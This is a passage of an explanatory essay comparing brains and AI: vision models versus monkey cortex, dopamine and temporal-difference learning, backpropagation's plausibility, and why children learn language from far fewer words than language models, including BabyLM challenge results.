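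More data seems to help. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict the worms' later brain activity. The predictions were accurate for about 20 time steps, or 14 seconds, and each doubling of the data divided the error by about 1.57. If that trend continued, predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. Scaling laws for language models are similar, but people had already written much of the text those models learned from, while neuroscientists have to make every recording themselves.

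Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with worms, fish larvae and flies. Their report's summary suggests that a brain with fewer than a million neurons could be emulated within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The authors, who include Shiu, hope to attract people and money to the field, so their forecast may be optimistic. A successful fly emulation would let researchers remove one biological detail at a time, such as neuropeptides or the differences between types of neuron, and see which abilities disappeared. That would help answer Dettmers's question of what an engineer can leave out.

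## Vision and reward learning, where brains and machines resemble each other

Fly researchers started from a brain's wiring and got a model of a few reflexes. In research on vision and on learning from reward, engineers instead took a few broad ideas from biology and built systems to do a job. Neuroscientists then found that the systems resembled parts of the brain.

### From cats' neurons to convolutional networks

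Starting in 1959, the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published recordings from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some neurons, which they called simple cells, fired most when a bar or edge lay at a particular angle in a particular place. Others, called complex cells, also responded most to one angle, but anywhere within a larger area. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell receives signals from many simple cells that respond most to the same angle in slightly different places.

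Convolutional networks, the type used in AlphaGo Zero and most image recognition of the 2010s, use both ideas. Suppose a filter covers a patch of 3 × 3 pixels, multiplies the brightness values in each row by −1, 0 and 1, and adds the results. If the patch is dark except for a bright right-hand column, each row has brightness 0, 0, 1 and gives 1, so the total is 3. If the patch is evenly bright, each row gives −1 + 0 + 1, so the total is 0. The filter detects vertical edges, and the network applies it at every position, as if it had a simple cell for that angle everywhere. A later step called pooling keeps only the largest result from each small neighbourhood. Like a complex cell, it gives the same response if the edge moves slightly.

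Reusing the filter also saves parameters. A layer that turns a 28 × 28 pixel image into another of the same size would need 614,656 weights if every input were connected to every output, while the filter needs only nine.

Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron of 1980 alternated layers modelled on simple and complex cells in the visual cortex. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network with backpropagation to read handwritten postcodes. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a much larger one on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The right category was missing from its five best guesses for about 15% of test images, compared with 26% for the next best entry in that year's competition. Although it wasn't programmed to detect edges, many of the filters in its first layer came to detect edges at particular angles, as simple cells do.

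In MIT's *To advance artificial intelligence, reverse-engineer the brain*, the neuroscientist James DiCarlo credited the 2012 breakthrough to engineers and brain scientists working together, and called reverse engineering "the way forward" for AI. The layout did come from the brain, but it was already 32 years old. The biggest changes since then had been in the number of labelled photographs and the speed of the chips. In vision, therefore, an idea from neuroscience needed scale before it became very useful.

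### Predicting neurons in monkeys

DiCarlo's laboratory also tested whether such networks process images as brains do. In 2014 Daniel Yamins, DiCarlo and colleagues showed macaque monkeys 5,760 images of 64 objects, including faces, cars and fruit, in varying positions against unrelated backgrounds. Electrodes recorded activity at 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, or IT, an area late in the visual pathway that is important for recognising objects. Separately, the researchers searched through thousands of convolutional designs for ones that recognised objects well. They did not use the recordings to choose or train a network.

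No unit in the network corresponds to a particular neuron, so the researchers predicted the response at each site as a weighted sum of the outputs of the network's last layer. They chose the weights using some of the images and tested the predictions on the rest. They also allowed for noise, because a neuron responds a little differently each time the same picture is shown. If noise causes 20% of the variation in a neuron's responses, a model that accounts for 40% of all the variation has accounted for half of the variation that any model could predict.

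By this measure, the network predicted about 48.5% of the variation in IT, roughly twice as much as earlier models. Networks that were better at recognising objects also tended to predict the neurons' responses better. An earlier layer best predicted V4, which comes before IT in the visual pathway, so the network's order of processing was similar to the brain's.

The result suggests that the task pushes brains and networks towards similar representations, meaning similar patterns of activity for similar images. It doesn't show that their circuits are similar, and half the predictable variation remained unexplained. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb says that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all".

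### Whether bigger models are more like brains

If recognising objects better makes a network more brain-like, larger networks should keep getting closer to the brain. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, tested this with more than 600 networks that varied in architecture, size and number of training photographs. They measured how well the networks matched neurons in four visual areas of monkeys, including V4 and IT, and separately measured the match to behaviour by checking whether the networks confused the same objects as primates did. On both measures, 1 is the best possible score.

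They fitted a curve to each kind of match, where *C* is the training compute divided by 10¹³ FLOP:

match to behaviour = 1 − 1.4/*C*^0.06

match to neurons = 0.48 − 0.55/*C*^0.16

| Training compute (FLOP) | Match to behaviour, from the curve | Match to neurons, from the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 10²¹ | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.48 |

The match to behaviour is still improving slowly. Halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times as much compute, and the curve may not hold far beyond the models that Gokce and Schrimpf tested. The match to neurons has almost stopped improving. Its limit of 0.48 is an average of scaled correlations across four brain areas, so its resemblance to the 2014 figure of 48.5%, which is a share of the variation, is a coincidence.

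Design mattered most when training was short. Some convolutional networks matched the neurons fairly well before any training, so part of the resemblance comes from the layout that engineers borrowed from the brain. Transformers started with a weaker match and needed many more images, but with enough training all the architectures reached about the same level. Adding images helped more than adding parameters, provided the images were varied; training on handwritten digits hardly helped.

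*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) repeated the comparison on eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people, made with electrodes, brain scanners and sensors on or near the scalp. The match levelled off in every kind of recording. Training the networks partly on brain recordings improved the match moderately for nearly all the datasets, but the largest gains came from using more recordings to fit the translation between network and brain. Some of the apparent gap may therefore come from how researchers make the comparison, and better networks could not close that part.

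Other researchers have found that the best vision models are becoming less like brains. *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) cites work by Linsley, Feng and Serre showing that as networks' accuracy at labelling photographs rises above about 70%, they predict IT neurons less well and agree less with human judgements. The second finding conflicts with Gokce and Schrimpf's curve for behaviour, so the result may depend on which judgements researchers test. Mineault also describes an experiment in which Muzellec and Kar found it harder to predict a network's activity from the brain's than the reverse, which suggests that networks pick up many image features that the brain does not use.

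Past a certain point, a network can get better at recognizing images without becoming more like a brain. Engineers kept improving image recognition after the match between networks and neurons had stalled.

### Learning from errors in prediction

Reward learning has a similar history, except that the machine's method came before the discovery in the brain. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, drawing on psychologists' theories of animal learning, developed temporal-difference learning. It addresses a problem that any learner faces when rewards come late, which is how to tell which earlier events predicted them. The learner keeps a prediction of future reward for each situation and corrects it as soon as a better prediction is available, without waiting for the reward itself. The correction depends on an error:

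error = reward received + new prediction of future reward − earlier prediction

Suppose a monkey sees a light, then hears a tone, then gets a juice reward of 1. All its predictions start at 0, and after each error it moves the earlier prediction halfway towards the sum of the reward and the new prediction. In the first trial, the only error comes with the juice, 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the prediction at the tone rises to 0.5. In the second trial, the error at the tone is 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, which raises the prediction at the light to 0.25. The error at the juice is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, which raises the prediction at the tone to 0.75. The light comes at random times, so nothing predicts it, and the prediction just before it stays at 0.

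| Trial | Error at light | Error at tone | Error at juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Juice withheld after many trials | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The error moves from the reward to the earliest event that predicts it. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that dopamine neurons, which release dopamine across large parts of the brain, behave in the same way. In Schultz's earlier recordings from monkeys, these neurons at first fired a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a monkey had learned that a signal predicted the juice, they fired at the signal and no longer reacted to the juice. If the juice didn't come, their firing dropped at the moment it was due.

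Later experiments showed that the signal can cause learning. Animals normally learn little about a new cue if another cue already predicts the reward, because there is no prediction error. In 2013 Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons when an already predicted reward arrived. This created an artificial error signal, and the rats learned about the new cue.

The theory now faces serious challenges. Some dopamine neurons respond when an animal starts to move, which a pure error signal doesn't explain. In 2022 Jeong, Namboodiri and colleagues gave mice sugar water at random times and found that the dopamine response grew with experience, although standard versions of the theory predicted that it would not. They proposed that animals work backwards from a reward to learn what usually precedes it. Qian and colleagues replied in 2025 that temporal-difference learning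 fits related experiments better than this rival if the model also tracks the waiting periods between cues. That defence is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since researchers can choose what they assume the animal tracks.

AI has also helped neuroscientists refine their theory of reward learning. Some of DeepMind's programs learned to predict the whole range of possible rewards instead of only the average. In 2020 Dabney and colleagues found signs of the same kind of prediction in mice, whose dopamine neurons differed in how large a reward had to be before they signaled that it was better than expected.

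### Why neurons may not use backpropagation

Temporal-difference learning needs only a single error signal, which the brain can broadcast widely, but a network that recognises objects needs a separate correction for each of its millions of connections. Artificial networks compute these corrections by backpropagation. In the 1980s, Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, and others objected that real neurons could hardly do the same.

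Backpropagation calculates how a unit in a middle layer affected the output by multiplying the output's error by the weight of the connection between them. Synapses carry signals in only one direction, so a neuron has no obvious way to detect the strength of its synapses onto other neurons. Backpropagation also stores the activity from the forward pass until the errors come back, but the brain keeps receiving new signals from the eyes in the meantime. Finally, the errors can be positive or negative, but a neuron's spikes have no sign.

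In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues found that the backward connections don't need the same weights as the forward ones. Their method, called feedback alignment, sends errors back through fixed random weights. A tiny network shows why this can work. It multiplies an input of 1 by *w*₁ and then by *w*₂, and should output 1. The weight *w*₁ starts at 0 and *w*₂ at −0.5. Backpropagation would multiply the error by *w*₂ as it sends it back, but this network multiplies it by a fixed weight of 1, which has the opposite sign.

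If each step changes a weight by half its correction, *w*₁ first rises to 0.5 and the output worsens from 0 to −0.25. But *w*₁ is now positive, so the ordinary correction increases *w*₂. After two more steps, *w*₂ is about 0.49 and the output is 0.85. The forward weight *w*₂ now has the same sign as the fixed backward weight, so errors sent back through the fixed weight change *w*₁ in the right direction.

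Feedback alignment works on simple tasks, but in 2018 Bartunov and colleagues found that it and several related methods did far worse than backpropagation at recognising varied photographs. In 2019 Akrout and colleagues came close to backpropagation on such photographs by training the backward weights too. In another proposal, predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of a neighbouring layer, and separate neurons signal the error. Each synapse can then adjust using only nearby signals, and in some conditions the result is close to that of backpropagation. Other models put the error signal in a neuron's dendrites, away from the part that fires. Researchers have not established that the cortex uses any of these methods.

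Networks trained in different ways can reach similar representations. In Gokce and Schrimpf's experiments, networks that learned without labels matched neurons about as well as networks that learned from labelled photographs. If different learning rules also lead to similar results, an engineer can use whichever is most convenient and doesn't need to discover the brain's. But neuroscientists can't use a good match between a network and the cortex to work out how the cortex learned. The brain's rule might still be worth copying if it needs fewer examples or less energy to reach similar results.

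### How much AI owes to neuroscience

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) traces all the major leaps in AI to neuroscience, starting with the first mathematical models of neurons in the 1940s. Hassabis and colleagues made a similar case in 2017. One of their examples was a DeepMind program that learned Atari games partly by storing its experiences and training on them again, much as the hippocampus seems to replay recent events during rest.

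In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zador, Richards and colleagues called for more investment in research that joins neuroscience and AI. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to behave like a real one. An artificial beaver, for instance, might have to build a dam. The journal version appeared in 2023, when language models were making conversation look easier for machines than behaving like an animal.

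According to Stanford, Yamins himself has argued that AI doesn't need the latest neuroscience. Transformers, which took little from the brain, are evidence for his view. In 2018 DiCarlo listed things no machine could do, including using language to communicate, writing poetry and creating mathematics. He described a race between reverse engineering and "forward engineering that ignores the brain". Forward engineering has since been first to produce machines that do all three.

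Influence now often runs from engineering to neuroscience. Murray's *The promise of NeuroAI* quotes the cognitive scientist Sam Gershman, who argued in 2024 that engineering problems constrain algorithms more tightly than facts about the brain do, and that engineers' algorithms often turn out to be good models of the brain. The networks that predicted IT neurons fit this description well, but temporal-difference learning fits only partly, because Sutton and Barto started from theories of animal behaviour.

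David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who spent nearly two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs, co-signed the 2022 call for investment. He discussed how neuroscience and AI had diverged, and where they might still meet, in The Transmitter's October 2026 interview *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* The magazine's summary was that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still offer AI undiscovered insights in the long term.

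Energy efficiency is one of the better candidates for such a secret. According to The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks*, up to 90% of spikes fail to release any transmitter at a synapse. The brain evidently works well despite this. Computer chips use a lot of energy to ensure that a 0 never becomes a 1, so algorithms that tolerate errors could save much of it. Engineers do not yet know how to build networks that compute this way. If they succeed, this lesson from the brain will let AI use less energy, but it will not by itself give AI a new ability.

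AI did borrow from biology in vision and reward learning, but only a few simple ideas, such as local filters, pooling and learning from prediction errors. Hubel and Wiesel's findings can be summarized in a paragraph, and engineers could use them without knowing how the cat's cortex learned or what most of its neurons were connected to.

### Whether prediction explains the brain

Some neuroscientists now want to apply the methods of language models to the brain by training very large networks on recordings of brain activity. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others released or began building such models in 2026, and that several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars. On 11 November, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Bing Brunton and Patrick Mineault on whether models that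 predict brain activity will also explain it, and whether explaining it requires a model of the body.

Mineault starts from the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which Huh and colleagues put forward in 2024. They proposed that networks trained on large and varied data converge on the same representations because they are all learning about the same world. If brains converge on them too, neuroscientists could wait for AI to improve. Mineault's collaborator Shahab Bakhtiari says that many neuroscientists are in something like a "research depression" because AI has removed so much of the mystery. Mineault accepts convergence as the default and concludes that researchers should study where capable networks and brains differ. These differences may reveal the constraints the brain works under, and perhaps why it is so robust. He has good evidence that waiting will not be enough, because networks'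 match to IT neurons has stalled.

Brunton, who led the digital sphinx study, thinks the future of the field lies in models with bodies. One reason, according to The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar*, is that an animal's movements determine what its senses pick up next. A network that labels still photographs has no control over which image it receives next. This is a strong objection to treating such a network as a model of all of vision, but a weaker one to using it to model the first fraction of a second after an image appears, which is what Yamins and his colleagues measured.

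The neuroscientist Anthony Zador doubts that accurate prediction amounts to understanding. In *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* (2026), he compares large brain models to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions well for centuries by adding circles to circles. Newton's theory was barely more accurate at first, he writes, but a single law covered the planets, the tides and falling apples. Hubel and Wiesel's account of the visual cortex was useful to engineers partly because it was similarly compact. Fukushima could not have learned what to build from a network with a billion parameters, even if it predicted the same neurons perfectly.

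Experiments can at least separate models that seem equally good. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes a test of leading models that had predicted brain activity about equally well. Researchers used each model to design images intended to make neurons fire at chosen levels, then showed the images to monkeys while recording their brain activity. Some models gave much better control of the neurons than others.

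## How children learn language from far less data

Engineers have built machines that recognise images, play Go and prove theorems while borrowing only a few ideas from the brain. But these machines learn from much more data than people do, which is the strongest remaining reason to think engineers still have something important to learn from the brain. The comparison is clearest for language, because researchers can estimate how many words a child hears and count how many a model is trained on.

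### The size of the gap

American children hear fewer than 100 million words before adolescence, according to *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion tokens. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so that is roughly 11 trillion words, or 110,000 for each word a child hears. Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens for Qwen 3 in 2025, which raises the ratio to about 270,000.

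The figure for children is approximate. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the psychologist Frank (2023) put the gap at four or five orders of magnitude. His code for a graph of the gap, posted by mcfrank (2024) as *Figure from Frank (2024) "Bridging the Data Gap"*, assumes that a child takes in between 100,000 and a million words a month. The upper estimate adds 250,000 words a week after the age of five. By 13, the estimated total is between about 16 million and 260 million words. Llama 3 was trained on more than 40,000 times as many words as even the upper estimate.

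### Whether the comparison is fair

Llama 3 learned a great deal that no child knows. Computer code made up 17% of its training text, and training collections usually include dozens of languages. A model that only had to speak English as well as a 13-year-old would need less text. Models also have the advantage of text that is already divided into words, while a child hears a continuous stream of sound.

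Children learn from much more than words. In 2006 Koch and colleagues estimated, from recordings of guinea-pig retinas, that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. A child is awake for about 200 million seconds before adolescence, so one eye would send about 2 × 10¹⁵ bits in that time. If a token carries about four bits of information, Qwen 3's training text held 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bits, so the child received about 14 times as much through one eye.

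Much of that visual information is repetitive, and people born blind receive none of it, yet they become fluent speakers and capable thinkers. Deafblind people can learn language through touch. The quantity of sensory data therefore can't be the main reason children need so few words, although touching things, moving around and being with other people may still matter.

Evolution also gave children a head start, since a newborn's brain isn't a random network. Dubey and colleagues showed in 2018 how much people rely on what they already know. They altered a simple video game so that ladders, enemies and keys no longer looked like what they were. People finished the original in under two minutes but needed more than 20 for the hardest version. A curiosity-driven program with no prior information about what ladders are for did about as well without most of these clues as with them. The experiment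 can't separate what the players had inherited from what they had learned as children.

### The BabyLM challenge

A fairer test trains a model on about as many words as a child encounters, then tests it on something children can do. Researchers have competed on this kind of test every year since 2023 in the BabyLM challenge. The current rules limit the training text to 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). Since 2025, they have also limited rereading to the equivalent of about ten passes through the full amount of text, because the organisers thought that hundreds of repetitions were unlike anything a child experiences.

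The best-known test in the challenge, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon collected the scores in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026).

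| Learner | Words of training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design | 100 million | 75% |
| ELC-BERT, a 2023 winner | 10 million | 80% |
| GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| Individual adults | | About 90% |

GPT-BERT scores close to adults on this test, but small models do much worse on the rarer constructions that linguists argue about. One is the rule for turning a statement with two auxiliary verbs into a question, as in the earlier unicorn example. GPT-2-type models scored barely above chance on forming questions, and did no better when trained on 50 million words than on 10 million. Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that children process grammar much as adults do by age five, after hearing about 50 million words.

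The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in the 1960s that what children hear fits too many possible grammars, so they must be born with constraints on which ones they consider. Some researchers think language models have refuted him. Bazin and colleagues reply that models trained on about as many words as a child hears haven't shown this, because they still fail on the constructions at issue. They add that these failures don't prove Chomsky right either, since a better general-purpose learner might succeed.

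Small models also lack the most useful ability of large ones, which is learning tasks reliably from examples in a prompt. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) could not get small models to do this in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*. They point out that the induction heads Olsson and colleagues studied formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The larger BabyLM track allows only a billion words, including repeats.

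### What has worked with little text

Most of the winning teams changed the network or its training task rather than trying to imitate how children learn. In ELC-BERT, each layer can draw on all the layers before it. GPT-BERT learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words. One of the 2025 winners also learned to fill in missing words, but its training concentrated on the words it predicted least accurately. In the 100-million-word track that year, no new entry beat GPT-BERT's average score on the language tasks.

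The most popular idea every year has been to start with simple text and move on to harder text, as parents and schools do, but this has not brought consistent gains. Models also haven't clearly benefited from the way adults talk to children. When researchers trained GPT-2 models on 4.3 million words, a model trained on transcripts of conversations with children did no better on BLiMP than one trained on Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that children and language models learn in different ways.

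Technology Networks' *Toddlers Still Learn Language Faster Than AI* describes a theory by Caroline Rowland and colleagues that children learn language so well because they learn actively, socially and with all their senses. In BabyLM, some models were trained in simple versions of these ways, either with captioned pictures or with feedback from a larger model. The entries with pictures never beat the organisers' models, and those with feedback never beat the best text-only entries. This is weak evidence against the theory, because a captioned picture is a poor substitute for handling a cup while a parent talks about it.

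An AI system did the research behind the highest score in the 10-million-word track in September 2026. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* how their system, Qiushi Engine, read the literature, designed methods and ran the experiments. One problem it worked on was that models often guess a word from its neighbours. If a story says someone moved a key from a drawer to a box, a model may still link "key" with "drawer". The system therefore hid more of the nearby clues during training, so the model had to use information from further back.

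Its best model averaged 42.25 across nine measures, compared with 41.80 for the best outside entry on the public leaderboard, which is separate from the official awards. The average isn't a percentage of language understood, since two of the measures compare the model with human reading times and the order in which children learn words. The ten models that Yang and colleagues compared did poorly at following objects as they move, scoring between 17% and 29%. The 2025 version of this test offered five answers, so guessing would have scored 20%.

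Other work has extended the challenge beyond English. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports 86% on a grammar test in Quebec French for a model trained on no more than 100 million words, although scores on tests in different languages aren't directly comparable. In *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), 18 teams competed, and a different model won each of the three tracks.

Lee and colleagues (2026) reduced the amount of text a model needs by first training it on 160 million tokens of patterns from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to a rule the model has to infer. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one without this preparation, and it did better than one prepared on ten times as many tokens of web text. Training on the patterns seems to teach the model to look for hidden rules, which gives it a small part of the head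 start that children get from evolution.

### A teacher inside the brain

Adam Marblestone, who runs the non-profit Convergent Research and used to work on DeepMind's neuroscience team, thinks researchers have neglected the goals that the brain trains itself to meet. In an essay for Asterisk, he argued that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but still use very simple training signals, such as errors in predicting the next word. He suspects that evolution gave the brain many specialised signals, which teach different regions different things and switch on at different ages.

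Marblestone builds on the work of Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part, which includes the cortex, begins life knowing little and builds a model of the world. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely fixed at birth. It supplies reflexes, rewards and other signals that determine what the learning part learns.

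A baby's interest in faces shows how the two could work together. A newborn's cortex has not yet learned what a face is, but the superior colliculus, a small visual region in the brainstem, has an inborn ability to crudely detect faces. When it detects one, the steering part can turn the baby's eyes towards the face and make looking at it rewarding. The cortex then gets many good views of faces and learns to tell people apart.

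Byrnes proposes that other circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, learn to predict what the steering part is about to do. Suppose a baby often hears her mother's voice just before her mother's face appears. The neurons that respond to the voice come to predict her reaction to the face, so the voice alone starts to trigger that reaction. In this way, a fixed instinct can come to respond to people, words and ideas that evolution could not have anticipated.

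Such signals could make each word more informative. In 2012 Ullman, Harari and Dorfman built a computer model that learned to recognise hands by noticing what makes other objects move. With a built-in face detector as well, it could learn where people are looking, because people tend to look at what their hands are doing. If a father says "spoon" in a kitchen with 16 objects in view, a child who follows his gaze might narrow the possible meanings from 16 to two. A text-only model can't use this clue. Inborn rules like those in the 2012 model might also be compact enough to fit in the genome.

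### Testing the idea with brain maps

Several findings suggest that the steering part is complex. In 2023 researchers found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. The fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which signal to different compartments of its main learning centre. When a young songbird practises alone, its dopamine neurons signal whether each note came close to the song it learned from an older bird, but they stop doing so when it sings to a mate.

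These findings show that brains have many inborn signals, but they don't show that the signals explain how children learn from so few words. Some of the extra cell types may simply control hunger, body temperature or hormones.

More complete brain maps could further test Byrnes's account. It would gain support if the maps showed many separate predictor circuits, each combining a wide range of learned inputs with one signal from the steering part. It would also gain support if species with different instincts differed mainly in their steering parts and had similarly wired cortexes. Few distinct signals and a specially wired human cortex would instead favour architecture as the explanation.

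Marblestone wants complete maps of several mammals' brains and a map of the human steering part. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he told Patel that neuroscientists don't even know yet whether the front of the cortex connects to hearing areas the same way it connects to visual ones. He thought a concerted effort could make real progress for hundreds of millions to a few billion dollars. Even a perfect map wouldn't show how much data the signals save, so engineers would have to train the same network with and without them to find out.

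Marblestone also conceded to Patel that language models have learned language without eye contact or any interest in people. He said Byrnes thinks a highly capable machine might need far fewer inborn signals than a person has. Social instincts are therefore not necessary for learning language, but they may help explain how children learn it from so little data.

### Other explanations

The brain may learn more from the same data. Marblestone considers the possibility that each area of cortex can predict any part of its input from any other part, whereas most language models predict only what comes next. The BabyLM results give this some support. ELC-BERT, which learned by filling in blanks, did better with 10 million words than a next-word predictor did with 100 million. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of filling in blanks, because ELC-BERT also had a different architecture and the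 2023 rules allowed unlimited passes through the training text.

The brain also has far more synapses than most models have parameters, and larger models generally need less data. But if the scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues applies, size can't make up for the whole difference in data. Under that law, cutting the text by a factor of 110,000 makes the part of the loss that depends on text 48 times as large, however many parameters the model has. The law describes transformers trained on many more words than a child hears, so it may not hold for brains.

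Some researchers think people learn quickly because they can practise in their heads. EfficientZero V2, a program from 2024, learns a model of a video game and uses it to plan. After the equivalent of two hours' play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human benchmark on 15 of them. On *Private Eye*, a game of exploration with few rewards, it scored 100 points, compared with about 70,000 for people. A learned model can greatly reduce the experience a program needs, but it doesn't replace a person's knowledge of what is worth trying.

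Children also keep learning, whereas a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. A child who misuses a word can be corrected on the spot and use it properly for life. A model can use a correction while it remains in the prompt, but retaining it usually requires more training, which can damage what the model has already learned. In controlled tasks, Yang and colleagues found that a model could recover its performance on familiar examples after further training and still fail to apply the same method to new ones. A model that keeps learning therefore needs some way to protect old skills, which Sutton and others are trying to develop.

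Another view is that the gap mostly reflects unfair comparisons and developers' lack of effort to use less data. Text was so plentiful that they had little reason to economise. A teenager may learn to drive in 30 hours, but only after years of learning about roads, objects and other people. Byrnes has replied that no existing program could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds and watching videos, then learn to drive in 30 hours with minimal instruction. This is a good reply because it also gives the program years of prior learning.

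Engineers have found ways to get more from the same text. Training a model on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training it on an equal amount of new text. In 2025 researchers trained a model to write new documents related to the ones it had read, and this brought up to 60% of the improvement they got from 20 times as much original text. These savings are useful but fall far short of a factor of 100,000. Engineers may close more of the gap without neuroscience, as they have done with other abilities, but they haven't yet built a machine that learns all of a five-year-old's grammar from the number of words a five-year-old has heard.

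### When there is little to learn from

For common tasks, the gap may matter little, because a developer can train a model once and copy it millions of times. It matters more where data are scarce. BabyBabelLM, a collection of training text suitable for children in 45 languages, has only about a million words for each language in its smallest group. By Frank's upper estimate, a child could hear that many words in a month. Wilcox and colleagues make the same point about specialised fields, where developers cannot buy the text they need if nobody has written it.

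Even a model trained on all available text can encounter new problems, such as an unknown disease or a machine that fails in an unfamiliar way. Large models often adapt well from a few examples, as GPT-6 Astra did in ARC-AGI-3's games. But thousands of practice games weren't enough to teach KataGo a general defence against rings. Doctors can't collect thousands of cases of a new disease before treating the first patients.
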